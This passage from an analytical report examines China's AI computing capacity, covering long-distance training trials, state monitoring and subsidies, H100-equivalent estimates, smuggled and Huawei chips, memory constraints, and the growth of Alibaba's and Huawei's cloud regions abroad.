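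China Telecom has also tested a longer path, a 500 km loop of fibre between Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing, and reached 97% to 99% of single-site performance, according to Developing Telecoms. The servers could exchange 102.4 terabits per second in total, 32 times the capacity of the long link, so the result didn't depend on unrealistically high link capacity. But the two places are much less than 500 km apart. The loop reproduces the round-trip delay of a long route, about 5 milliseconds, but not the problems of a network that crosses several provinces and carries other traffic.

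Claims for greater distances come with less detail. Liu puts the test facility at 98% of a single centre's efficiency, and Gizmodo (2025) describes it as a computing pool some 2,000 km wide. Both figures are hard to interpret without the number of chips and the distance between them. Liu also says that each of the 500,000 rounds takes about 16 seconds, which adds up to 93 days. Sending 200 gigabytes at 100 gigabits per second takes 16 seconds, so the figure may cover only the transfer. The facility is an experimental research network, as Tom's Hardware notes, and not a service that developers use for their main models. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with China Telecom and China Unicom, announced training on mixed chips over 1,500 km. Purple Mountain Laboratories regrets that the industry has disclosed so little about how such tests worked.

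According to the institute, none of these trials involved sites with different owners, and engineers set up almost all the trials by hand. A developer of a very large model would choose two or three sites with the same owner and the same chips, as close together as possible. The institute therefore expects the national network to serve ordinary companies that adapt an existing model, using perhaps a few dozen chips for three days. That is a sensible market, but it weakens the case for training across sites. A few dozen chips fit in a handful of servers, so it would usually be simpler to send the whole job to one site.

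### Seeing, steering and ordering

Reports on the network often fail to distinguish between three powers the state might have over it: seeing where capacity is, using money to steer jobs towards it, and ordering jobs to run or stop. The evidence is much stronger for some of these powers than for others. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced what China Daily called "integrated, coordinated monitoring" of computing power nationwide. A month later Xinhua wrote of "monitoring and coordination", which sounds like a system that also directs the work.

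The state can see much of China's AI computing through a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory. In June the platform covered 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72% of the national total, including all ten hub clusters and some places outside the hubs. Deng Qing, who works on the network there, says scheduling requires live data on where resources are, how loaded they are and how much of them is in use. Such data can show that a thousand chips in Gansu are busy without showing whether they are training a chatbot or rendering a film. The 28% outside the platform may include some of the country's most important computing, if large technology companies have kept their private clusters out.

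The state does steer the use of computing power, but its influence is still weak. Its best-known tool is the computing voucher, a subsidy customers can put towards their computing bills. Lian reports that Hohhot budgets 50 million yuan a year for these vouchers and another 20 million for vouchers to use AI models. At DataCanvas's price, 50 million yuan would buy about 2.8 million units, or the output of some 320 A100s running at full speed all year. That is less than 0.1% of the 125 EFLOPS Hohhot reports. Vouchers that paid only part of each bill would reach more jobs, but they would still influence a very small share of the city's capacity.

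The state could also make more use of other ways to steer companies. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's forum that the 15th Five-Year Plan supports computing leases and government purchases of computing services. An industry ministry campaign aims to give small and medium-sized companies a broad, low-cost computing service by the end of 2028, according to GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes inclusive computing power* (2026). Science and Technology Daily mentions "computing banks", "computing supermarkets" and packages of tokens for these companies. All of these measures work by making computing offers more attractive, and companies can still buy elsewhere.

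There is little sign that officials can use the network to order a job to run, move or stop. The interconnection plan provides for rules on how owners join, operate and leave, which would be unusual if officials ran the network by command. Its emergency measures are meant to keep the platforms running, and the "unified emergency response" in the guidelines appears in a passage on security at the hubs. If the industry is still debating whether it needs a single scheduling authority, such an authority probably isn't giving orders yet.

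The Chinese state can give orders to computing providers without a national platform. It owns the big telecom operators and could tell China Mobile to clear space for a favoured project. It also has legal powers over private cloud companies, and could send orders directly to managers at Alibaba. Monitoring would help officials target such orders, because they would know which data centres had the right chips and how busy they were.

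## How much AI computing China has, and on whose chips

At the end of March 2026, China had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing power, officially called "intelligent" computing power. Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at the industry ministry, announced the total on 21 April, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). CGTN (2026) reports the same total in FP16. Zhou and Zhao (2026) reported for Xinhua that the total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier.

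### Converting the official total into H100s

An H100's peak speed is about 0.989 PFLOPS in FP16 without sparsity, so 1,882 EFLOPS (1,882,000 PFLOPS) equals the peak speed of about 1.9 million H100s. If operators included sparsity when they reported their chips' speeds, the equivalent is about 950,000 H100s.

| Date | Official total, in EFLOPS | Equivalent in H100s at peak |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
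| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

Xinhua also gives the June total in FP16, and the other figures in the table are assumed to be in FP16 too. The 2030 target comes from TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

Older official figures aren't comparable with this series. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites ministry figures of 280 EFLOPS for all computing at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS for AI. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 EFLOPS of AI computing in FP16 for June 2025. China can't have expanded its AI computing almost ninefold in six months, so the older figures are probably in FP32, like the national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025.

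An outside estimate supports the FP16 reading of the official figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China had 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips at the end of 2025, roughly a third of its AI computing. That implies a total of about 2 million, which is not far from the 1.6 million the official figure comes to in FP16. In FP32, it would come to almost 24 million.

The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) discusses a much larger discrepancy, between the March total and China's computing power on the Top500 list of supercomputers. The March total is more than 6,000 times higher because the list leaves out most AI data centres and measures a much slower kind of arithmetic. It ranks only machines whose owners choose to submit a score on an FP64 test.

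### Why the usable amount is smaller

Many of the machines are idle, even though the ministry put rack use at 71.4% in June.

The chips are also spread over many sites. By June China had 52 AI facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026). CAICT considers roughly that size necessary for training a large general-purpose model, so dozens of Chinese sites may be large enough, although their capacity also depends heavily on how fast the chips are. Few are large by world standards. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts three Chinese sites among the top 60. Huawei's Horinger site, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, holds about 3% of the official September total.

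Horinger also shows how much electricity older Chinese chips need. The site's 170 megawatts could power about 133,000 Nvidia H200s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, at 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server. That would provide about 64% more peak computing than Horinger has now.

Weak software lowers output further. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site to help, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

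If 40% of the capacity is idle and the rest does three quarters of the work that H100s would do in its place, the March figure of 1.9 million H100s falls to about 860,000. Both percentages are guesses. American data centres have idle chips too, so discounting only the Chinese figure for idleness would be unfair.

### American and Chinese shares of the world's AI computing

Epoch AI's latest estimate relies mainly on customs records. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade data can show where the chips go. With China's own production included, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese site yam News. China has about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip has about half the computing power of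 the average chip elsewhere.

| Estimate | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Computing power by the country where the chips end up, since 2022 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | | Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones |
| Earlier Epoch AI figures cited by Tao | About 70% | About 15% | Global AI computing |

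The 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and includes chips that Chinese companies keep abroad, which the customs estimate would count under the host country.

China's official total in June, equivalent to 2.2 million H100s, would be about 5% of the world's AI computing, half the share in the customs estimate. This assumes a world total of about 44 million, calculated from Liang's report that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, finished or under construction, have the capacity of 12 million H100s, about 27% of the AI computing deployed worldwide. The world total is rough because the 12 million includes unfinished sites. The official count may also miss private clusters and smuggled chips, whose owners have good reason not to report them.

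Smuggling is one of the largest sources of error. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. China had about 1.3 million more by other means, for a total of between 1.6 and 2.9 million at the end of 2025. Counts of individual data centres can miss capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on large clusters, warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

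Even at the top of that range, China has far less AI computing than the United States. By the customs estimate, the United States has about seven times as much, and Tao cites a RAND view that the US advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold.

A claim that China would overtake the United States in computing power by 2025 is consistent with these estimates if it refers to all computing. In the older official series, AI made up only 90 of China's 280 EFLOPS. The rest was mostly ordinary servers, which US chip controls barely affect and which China can buy or build in huge numbers. A country could lead in total computing power and still have a small share of the world's AI chips. China's own National Data Administration ranks the country second in AI computing in its report for 2025, according to CCPIT's summary.

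### Nvidia chips, bought and smuggled

Chinese companies bought many of their American chips legally. They bought some before the United States imposed its controls in October 2022, and others were weaker models, such as Nvidia's H800 and H20 and AMD's MI308X, designed to comply with the limits at the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups these chips with Huawei's Ascends in one "China" category, so it gives no direct split between American and Chinese hardware.

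Trade statistics offer some support for the smuggling estimates. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a sign of smuggling. Errors in customs records could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

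In January 2026 the US government began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case. Exporters must show, among other things, that the sales won't reduce the supply to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The Chinese government discouraged purchases, and at first no chips arrived.

Some H200s have arrived since. In late November, *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cited Reuters reporting that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. If five companies received 10,000 each, the deliveries would equal about 2% of the official September total. The chips in Hong Kong would add another 23%. At that point, Beijing was doing more than Washington to keep the largest known batch of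 American AI chips out of mainland China, probably to protect demand for Huawei's chips.

H200 sales would matter more if both governments allowed them without limit. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. That many chips would more than double the September total. CFR opposes loosening the controls, and it overstates Huawei's weakness. It writes that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, but a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

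### How fast Ascend chips are

Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs one PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, about half as much as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In 4-bit arithmetic, the Ascend reaches 2 PFLOPS and Nvidia's newer B300 reaches 13.5, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

The 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second between memory and processor. It suits the first stage of inference, when the model processes the request, because that stage requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte moved. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second, which suits the second stage, when the model generates its answer and the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory. If the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, they offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei's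 best chip is therefore more competitive for generating answers than its arithmetic speed suggests.

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks on one fast network, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips across 128 racks. A full system has about the same peak 4-bit speed as 17 racks of Nvidia's B300, so the buyer needs far more space, cabling and electricity for the same computing power.

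The links between distant chips are also weaker. In an Nvidia rack or a CloudMatrix, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei can't do this with 8,192 chips. It groups them by rack and then into pods of 1,024, and data passing between pods may have to wait. The system works best if software can keep most of the traffic local. Some models that divide their work among many small "experts" may suit it, because the experts exchange very short messages. Huawei has not published the network capacity measurements that would show how well the whole system performs.

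### Memory and manufacturing limits

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. Epoch puts the computing power of the 2026 chips at 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei.

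The tightest limit on China's production of AI chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies outside China make most of it, and US controls have blocked sales to China since December 2024. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before then, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, but Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

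The shortage shows in the chips Huawei is making this year:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese firms can supply |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. They provide a larger share of the computing power, roughly 43%, because by these estimates a 910C has about 0.8 times the peak speed of an H100, while a 950 has half. The 950 is newer but has a lower peak speed, partly because Huawei gave it less silicon. Many 910Cs contain processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Large chips are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably chose smaller ones to get more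 working chips from SMIC's less mature process.

SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Export controls bar SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Huawei can still put more silicon into each package, though Nvidia is doing the same, and Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chip generations.

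If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. The estimate depends heavily on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, increasing its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of 2028. In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory would support 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents.

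### The all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 chips

In July 2026, the server maker Sugon presented the Dawning 8000 at an AI conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

The wall of server racks displayed in Shanghai is good evidence that Sugon has a design and some of the hardware, but weak evidence that 100,000 chips are running together at one site. It is also unclear from the phrase "domestically produced" where the memory came from. If the chips are about half as fast as an H100, the full cluster would have the computing power of about 50,000 H100s, which is less than Horinger's and about 4% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

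A large training run would be stronger evidence of what Chinese chips can do. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If it is true, the failure of DeepSeek's R2 run is no longer a good guide to what Chinese hardware can do.

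### How much of the pool depends on American technology

American-designed chips probably provided more than half of China's AI computing at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips alone made up about a third of the 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates China had. If Huawei's 2025 chips had the same average computing power as its 2026 chips, its 2025 output came to about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or just under a quarter of the total. Huawei's earlier chips and those of other Chinese makers add to that share, but they would have to more than double it for Chinese chips to reach half.

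Chinese chips make up a growing share of China's new computing capacity. The official total grew by the equivalent of 1 million H100s in the first nine months of 2026. Huawei could have supplied up to about two thirds of that if it spread its output evenly over the year and sold almost all of it in China. Other Chinese makers, smuggled chips and the first H200s would account for the rest.

Huawei's output depends partly on foreign technology. In 2026, Chinese firms could supply the memory for chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, a fifth of the official September total. Even these chips come from factories that use imported lithography machines. But SMIC already has those machines, and Chinese data centres already have their Nvidia chips, so new export controls can do little about either.

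The controls have more effect on growth. To reach its 2030 target, China must add the equivalent of 7.3 million H100s to its September total. Huawei could not supply that many if its output using Chinese memory stayed near the 1 million a year estimated for 2028. China would need to increase memory production very rapidly, get many more chips from its other chip makers, or import large numbers of Nvidia chips, which the US and Chinese governments would both have to allow.

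## Alibaba and Huawei cloud regions abroad

By late November 2026 Alibaba had about 46 data centres in 18 cloud regions outside China. Huawei's worldwide network was slightly larger than Alibaba's in 2025, and Huawei sells AI computing in Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Neither company publishes how many AI chips it has abroad. The available evidence suggests that most of these sites do ordinary cloud work and that a few also run AI models.

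### Where Alibaba has expanded

In September 2025 Alibaba had 91 availability zones in 29 regions, according to Alibaba Cloud (2025). In June 2026 Alibaba Cloud announced 105 zones in 32 regions. By September 2026 it had 107 zones in 31 regions, according to a company press release reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz as *Alibaba Cloud Expands Global Infrastructure and AI Portfolio* (2026). It seemed to lose a region while adding zones, which the announcements after June explain.

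| Date | Zones | Regions | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 91 | 29 | |
| June 2026 | 105 | 32 | Openings in Dubai, Tokyo, Paris, Johor and Mexico, and probably some in China |
| Mid-August 2026 | 104 | 30 | Two Chinese regions gone, one new data centre in Seoul |
| Late August 2026 | 106 | 31 | Brazil opened with two zones |
| September 2026 | 107 | 31 | One more zone, probably in China |
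| October 2026 | 109 | 32 | Amsterdam opened with two zones |

The two regions that disappeared were almost certainly Nanjing and Fuzhou, so Alibaba closed regions only in China. In July Alibaba Cloud listed each with a single zone and marked both as closing down. Subtracting those two zones from 105 and adding the new one in Seoul gives 104. w.media's *Alibaba Cloud expands South Korean footprint with third data center* reports the same total for August, spread across 30 regions.

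The extra zone in September was probably in China too, because the known openings abroad account for all the overseas growth. TMTPost (钛媒体) counted 12 new overseas zones between January and late October: two each in Johor, Paris, Brazil, Amsterdam and Tokyo, and one each in Seoul and Mexico. In November Alibaba opened a third data centre in Johor, its sixth in Malaysia, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026).

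Adding these openings to the July list gives the following picture of the network abroad:

| Area | Regions | Zones |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Johor, Jakarta, Manila, Bangkok | 17 |
| Europe | Frankfurt, London, Paris, Amsterdam | 9 |
| Japan and South Korea | Tokyo, Seoul | 8 |
| Americas | Silicon Valley, Virginia, Mexico, Brazil | 8 |
| Middle East | Dubai, Riyadh | 4 |

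Each of Alibaba's overseas zones seems to be a single data centre. In June, for example, its five zones in Malaysia were five data centres. Its overseas regions are smaller than its domestic ones, with an average of 2.6 zones each. China, including Hong Kong, has about 64 zones in 14 regions, or 4.6 per region.

Southeast Asia has more of Alibaba's overseas data centres than any other area, and Malaysia has more than any other country. The Malaysian state of Johor lies just across the water from Singapore, and Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026) attributes part of Johor's appeal to spillover demand from Singapore.

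### The next regions and the 20-gigawatt target

Alibaba has mostly kept to its announced plans. In September 2025 it promised its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands within a year, and more in Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Dubai. By the end of August 2026, only the Dutch site had yet to open. The Amsterdam region opened with two data centres on 29 October, about five weeks late, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Cloud Launches First Public Cloud Region in the Netherlands* (2026).

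Alibaba's newest plan, from September 2026, includes opening its first regions in Türkiye and Finland within 12 months. The company also intends to add data centres in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and Hong Kong. Its record makes these openings fairly likely, but they can be as small as two modest buildings.

Alibaba's long-term target is more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, according to *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The target is global, so much of the capacity could be in China.

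Alibaba may struggle to pay for 20 gigawatts of AI data centres. They would cost about $330 billion at the rate Zakaria estimated for ChinaTalk, which was $6.6 billion for a 400-megawatt Chinese site with Huawei hardware. Alibaba currently plans to invest $53 billion in AI and cloud computing over three years, enough for about 3.2 gigawatts at that rate. The actual cost could be lower, because Alibaba already has some of the capacity and will fill part of the total with ordinary servers.

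Ma cites a Citigroup estimate that the target could support about $160 billion in yearly revenue from outside customers by fiscal 2033. Alibaba's cloud business took in about $7 billion from such customers in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews. At that rate, its yearly revenue from them would have to grow almost sixfold to match the estimate.

### Huawei and Tencent

Huawei Cloud had 34 regions and 101 zones worldwide in 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei Cloud expands global footprint* (2025). These totals include China. They were slightly higher than Alibaba's that September, although each company defines regions and zones for itself. Huawei says it serves customers in more than 170 countries, most of which have no Huawei region.

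Huawei's cloud regions outside mainland China include Riyadh, Cairo and Ireland, but it has described its AI services in most detail for Southeast Asia. A Huawei press release printed by Malay Mail (2026) lists five regions with 18 zones in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Alibaba has 14 zones in the same five places. Huawei advertises a delay of 50 milliseconds across its five-region network, which is short enough for a chatbot.

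Huawei says it has built a "local cloud" in Malaysia with its partners, but the country is not on its list of regions. Alibaba has two regions of its own there.

Tencent also plans to open its first Malaysian cloud region, in Johor, starting with three zones, according to TechNode's *Tencent Cloud plans first Malaysian cloud region in Johor* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, it has signed a preliminary memorandum with a local company, Nourah Information Technology, to explore working together on cloud computing and AI.

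### How a company sets up a region

A cloud company opening a new region can build its own data centres, but renting space that already has power and cooling is usually quicker. BytePlus, the business cloud arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, is renting space in Saudi Arabia. Ma reports that the company's first region in the Middle East and Africa will use the existing data centres of Mobily, a Saudi telecom operator.

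ByteDance has also turned to outside developers in Malaysia. ServerNews, citing Bloomberg, reports a delay to $488 million of financing for Epoch Digital, which is building one of ByteDance's two projects there. Another $480 million, for a data centre that Aolani Cloud is building, was frozen after the United States tightened its chip export rules for Malaysia, Singapore and some other countries. Renting spares the cloud company much of the construction cost but makes its expansion dependent on lenders, who have good reason to hesitate if the tenant may be unable to get chips.

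Most of Alibaba's recent regions opened with two data centres, and adding a third makes them more reliable. With the third site in Seoul, Alibaba raised its guaranteed availability for South Korea from 99.95% to 99.99%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Launches Third Data Center in Korea*. This cuts the downtime allowed each year from about 4.4 hours to 53 minutes. Banks and online shops value this reliability, so a company has reason to add a building abroad even without plans for a large AI cluster.

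AI servers have become more expensive. In April 2026, Alibaba changed its prices for AI computing. Alibaba Cloud's notice, *Price adjustment for AI compute and storage services*, attributes the change to much higher costs for core hardware.

A region usually opens with general services such as computing, storage and databases, and gets AI services later. ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reported that the Brazil region opened in August, with AI services for businesses to follow. Amsterdam also opened with general services first. Customers in Japan waited much longer for AI services. Alibaba made its model service, Model Studio, available from Tokyo only in June 2026, when it opened its fifth data centre there, according to Alibaba Cloud (2026).

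Many of the "agentic AI services" that Alibaba promises for new regions may not need AI chips on site. One, Agent Sandbox, gives an AI agent an isolated environment for running its code. Others monitor security or help maintain a company's systems. These tools can run on ordinary processors while the model that directs the agent runs in another region. Announcements of such services are therefore weak evidence that a region has AI hardware.

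Finally, the region needs customers. Chen Jing of the Society for the Study of Technological and Strategic Trends told Ma that Chinese cloud providers used to serve mainly Chinese businesses operating abroad, but now compete for local companies as well. Chinese businesses can still use the overseas regions very easily. Alibaba Cloud's *Purchasing resources in regions outside the Chinese mainland* explains that customers of its Chinese website can rent machines in those regions and pay in yuan. A games company in Hangzhou, for example, can put servers near its players in Bangkok this way.

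Local customers are often easier to reach through local firms. In Brazil, Alibaba works with Insi, which sells digital services to businesses, and 4Linux, which combines Alibaba's Qwen models with its own support. In Dubai, Alibaba's customers and partners include Wio Bank, according to Dubai Media Office's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Second Data Center in Dubai* (2025). The Indonesian delivery company Lion Parcel uses a Qwen model to read documents for its finance department. None of these uses would require a large cluster.

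Politics may bring Alibaba Cloud more customers. In July 2026 Gartner, a research and advisory company, wrote that geopolitical tension and demands for digital sovereignty had led customers in Europe, the Middle East, Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia to start assessing it. Those customers may not switch, because moving a company's systems to a new provider costs far more than assessing one.

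### Running a region versus selling the equipment

Chinese companies do not always run the cloud systems they sell abroad. In its own regions, Alibaba manages the servers and customer accounts, and can suspend either. It also sells much the same system, called Apsara Stack, for use in a customer's own building. The latest version has more than 80 cloud and AI products, and Alibaba markets it to banks, telecom operators and public bodies that want to keep owning their equipment. Huawei has a similar product, Huawei Cloud Stack.

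| Arrangement | Example | Who probably runs the servers |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own region | Alibaba in Paris | The cloud company |
| A region in a partner's data centre | BytePlus with Mobily in Saudi Arabia | The cloud company, while the partner controls the building |
| A cloud built with local partners | Huawei in Malaysia | Depends on the contract |
| Equipment and software on the customer's premises | Apsara Stack | The customer, with help from the supplier |

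A customer that owns its equipment can keep running it after a dispute with the supplier, at least for a while. The customer still needs updates, spare parts and probably some remote support, which Alibaba offers around the clock. The supplier therefore keeps some influence, but it can't shut the equipment off by closing the customer's account.

The arrangements in between are harder to classify from outside. Alibaba's list labels Riyadh a "partner region", which suggests that a Saudi company has a larger role there than local firms do in Alibaba's other regions. Huawei also uses the phrase "local cloud" in Nigeria, where it launched new AI services in August 2026, according to Huawei Cloud's *Press Releases*. Customers can infer from the phrase that their data stays in the country, but not who holds the administrator passwords.

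Alibaba has also begun to sell Smart Studio, software that lets other companies offer AI models under their own brands and handles the pricing, metering and billing. People who buy AI services from a local company may therefore not know that the underlying system is Chinese. Counts of Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud regions would not include these services if they ran in another company's data centre.

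### Which regions run AI models

Only four of Alibaba's 18 overseas regions have entry points to Model Studio. One of the four is in Virginia, where the US government has authority over the building as well as the chips. Alibaba's separate platform for AI developers is available in some of the other regions, so those regions probably have AI chips too.

Customers elsewhere can use these four regions remotely. The Dutch company orq.ai offers its clients Qwen models through Model Studio and promises to keep their data inside the European Union. It probably relies on Frankfurt, the only Model Studio entry point in the EU. A new region in Amsterdam can therefore help Alibaba win Dutch customers for its models before the region has its own AI chips.

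Alibaba offers Model Studio in Tokyo, which shows that it can serve models there but not how many chips it uses. A model service can start with perhaps a few dozen servers, so the Tokyo service might be running on 200 chips or 20,000.

Most of the AI chips in Alibaba's overseas regions are probably Nvidia's. Hawkins and colleagues found mostly Nvidia hardware across the nine providers they surveyed, according to ITPro. Beijing's instruction to use Nvidia chips only abroad also gives Alibaba a reason to install new Nvidia chips there when it can get them.

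That could change if Alibaba's own chips become plentiful. Its chip subsidiary, T-Head, expects to start mass production of the Zhenwu V900 in 2027, and Alibaba says it will be three times as fast as the current M890. Alibaba wants to rely less on foreign chips as T-Head's output grows. But it expects computing power to remain scarce for about two more years, particularly in China, so the early V900s will probably go to Chinese data centres. China Telecom owns a new cluster of 10,000 Zhenwu chips in southern China.

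During 2025, Huawei introduced its AI Compute Service in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Hong Kong, leaving the Philippines as the only one of its five Southeast Asian regions without it. In April 2026, it added a service that sells the output of ready-made models. The first six models were for answering questions and writing code, and came from the Chinese GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Qwen belongs to Alibaba, Huawei's main rival in the overseas cloud market.

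Huawei's best-known overseas example of AI training is its work for iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company that chose Singapore as its first destination abroad in 2023. Huawei says that within two weeks its AI Compute Service gave iFlytek the resources to train a language model, and that the training then ran for 60 days without interruption. The press release implies that this happened in Singapore but doesn't clearly say so.

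Sixty days without a fault would be impressive on a large cluster but fairly ordinary on a small one. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have a failure about every two days, and a cluster of 30 chips about every 60 days. Software can also hide some failures by switching to spare machines. Huawei did not publish the number or type of chips, or the size of the model. The claim is good evidence that iFlytek trained something on Huawei's cloud, but weak evidence of large-scale capacity in Singapore.

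Huawei's newer AI Cluster Service supports over 40 days of stable training and can recover from a fault within 10 minutes, according to *Huawei Cloud Rolls Out Enterprise AI Products Across the Board* (2026), a press release reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz. This is a more cautious claim than iFlytek's 60 days on the older service, possibly because the new figure is for much larger clusters.

### Have Ascend chips left China?

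Huawei's AI services abroad probably run at least partly on Ascend chips. US restrictions keep Huawei from buying Nvidia's advanced chips, and it markets its Ascend-based CloudMatrix system as part of these services. Some regions may also have older Nvidia hardware. Neither possibility is much help in estimating how many chips Huawei has abroad.

The most public attempt to place Huawei's Ascend chips abroad was in Malaysia. In May 2025 the country's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said that it would deploy 3,000 units of Ascend hardware by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation, and Huawei said that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. If the units were 910C chips, their combined peak speed would have equaled that of about 2,400 H100s, or roughly 3% of Huawei's site at Horinger. The plan drew attention far more because it would have been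 a national project on Chinese chips than because of its size.

Huawei now openly offers foreign customers access to its newest chips. It made its Ascend 950 cluster service available overseas on 30 November 2026, two months after launching it in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei has not said which countries have the chips or how many are there. The launch alone doesn't prove that any 950s have gone abroad, because foreign customers could be renting chips in China or Hong Kong.

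Huawei has a reason to send few Ascend chips abroad, if it sends any. It is expected to make 1.5 million in 2026, and they have to serve a domestic market that is short of good chips and has fewer alternatives. Foreign customers who can buy Nvidia hardware will usually want a substantial discount to choose Ascend, because moving their software to it takes work. Huawei would then earn less on each chip than it could in China. The exceptions are customers who can't get Nvidia chips or don't want to depend on the United States.

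### Compared with Amazon, Microsoft and Google

The two Oxford surveys show AI regions spreading beyond the United States and China. Other countries had 52 of the 101 regions with GPUs in 2023 and 84 of the 132 with AI chips in 2025. Part of the increase comes from three European providers added to the second survey, but the combined count for the United States and China was also slightly lower in 2025.

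The hardware in those other countries varies. Lehdonvirta and colleagues divided the world into a "Compute North", whose chips are good enough for training, a "Compute South", whose chips are better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Deserts", which have no AI chips in public clouds. Their method leaves out computing that the public can't rent, such as government-funded clusters, which the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* treats as a separate group.

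American companies have invested far more abroad than Chinese companies have. In Richardson and colleagues' figures, American projects outside the United States were worth almost ten times as much in total as all Chinese-operated projects, including those in China, and about four times as much on average. Gaps in the Chinese data would have to be very large to account for that difference.

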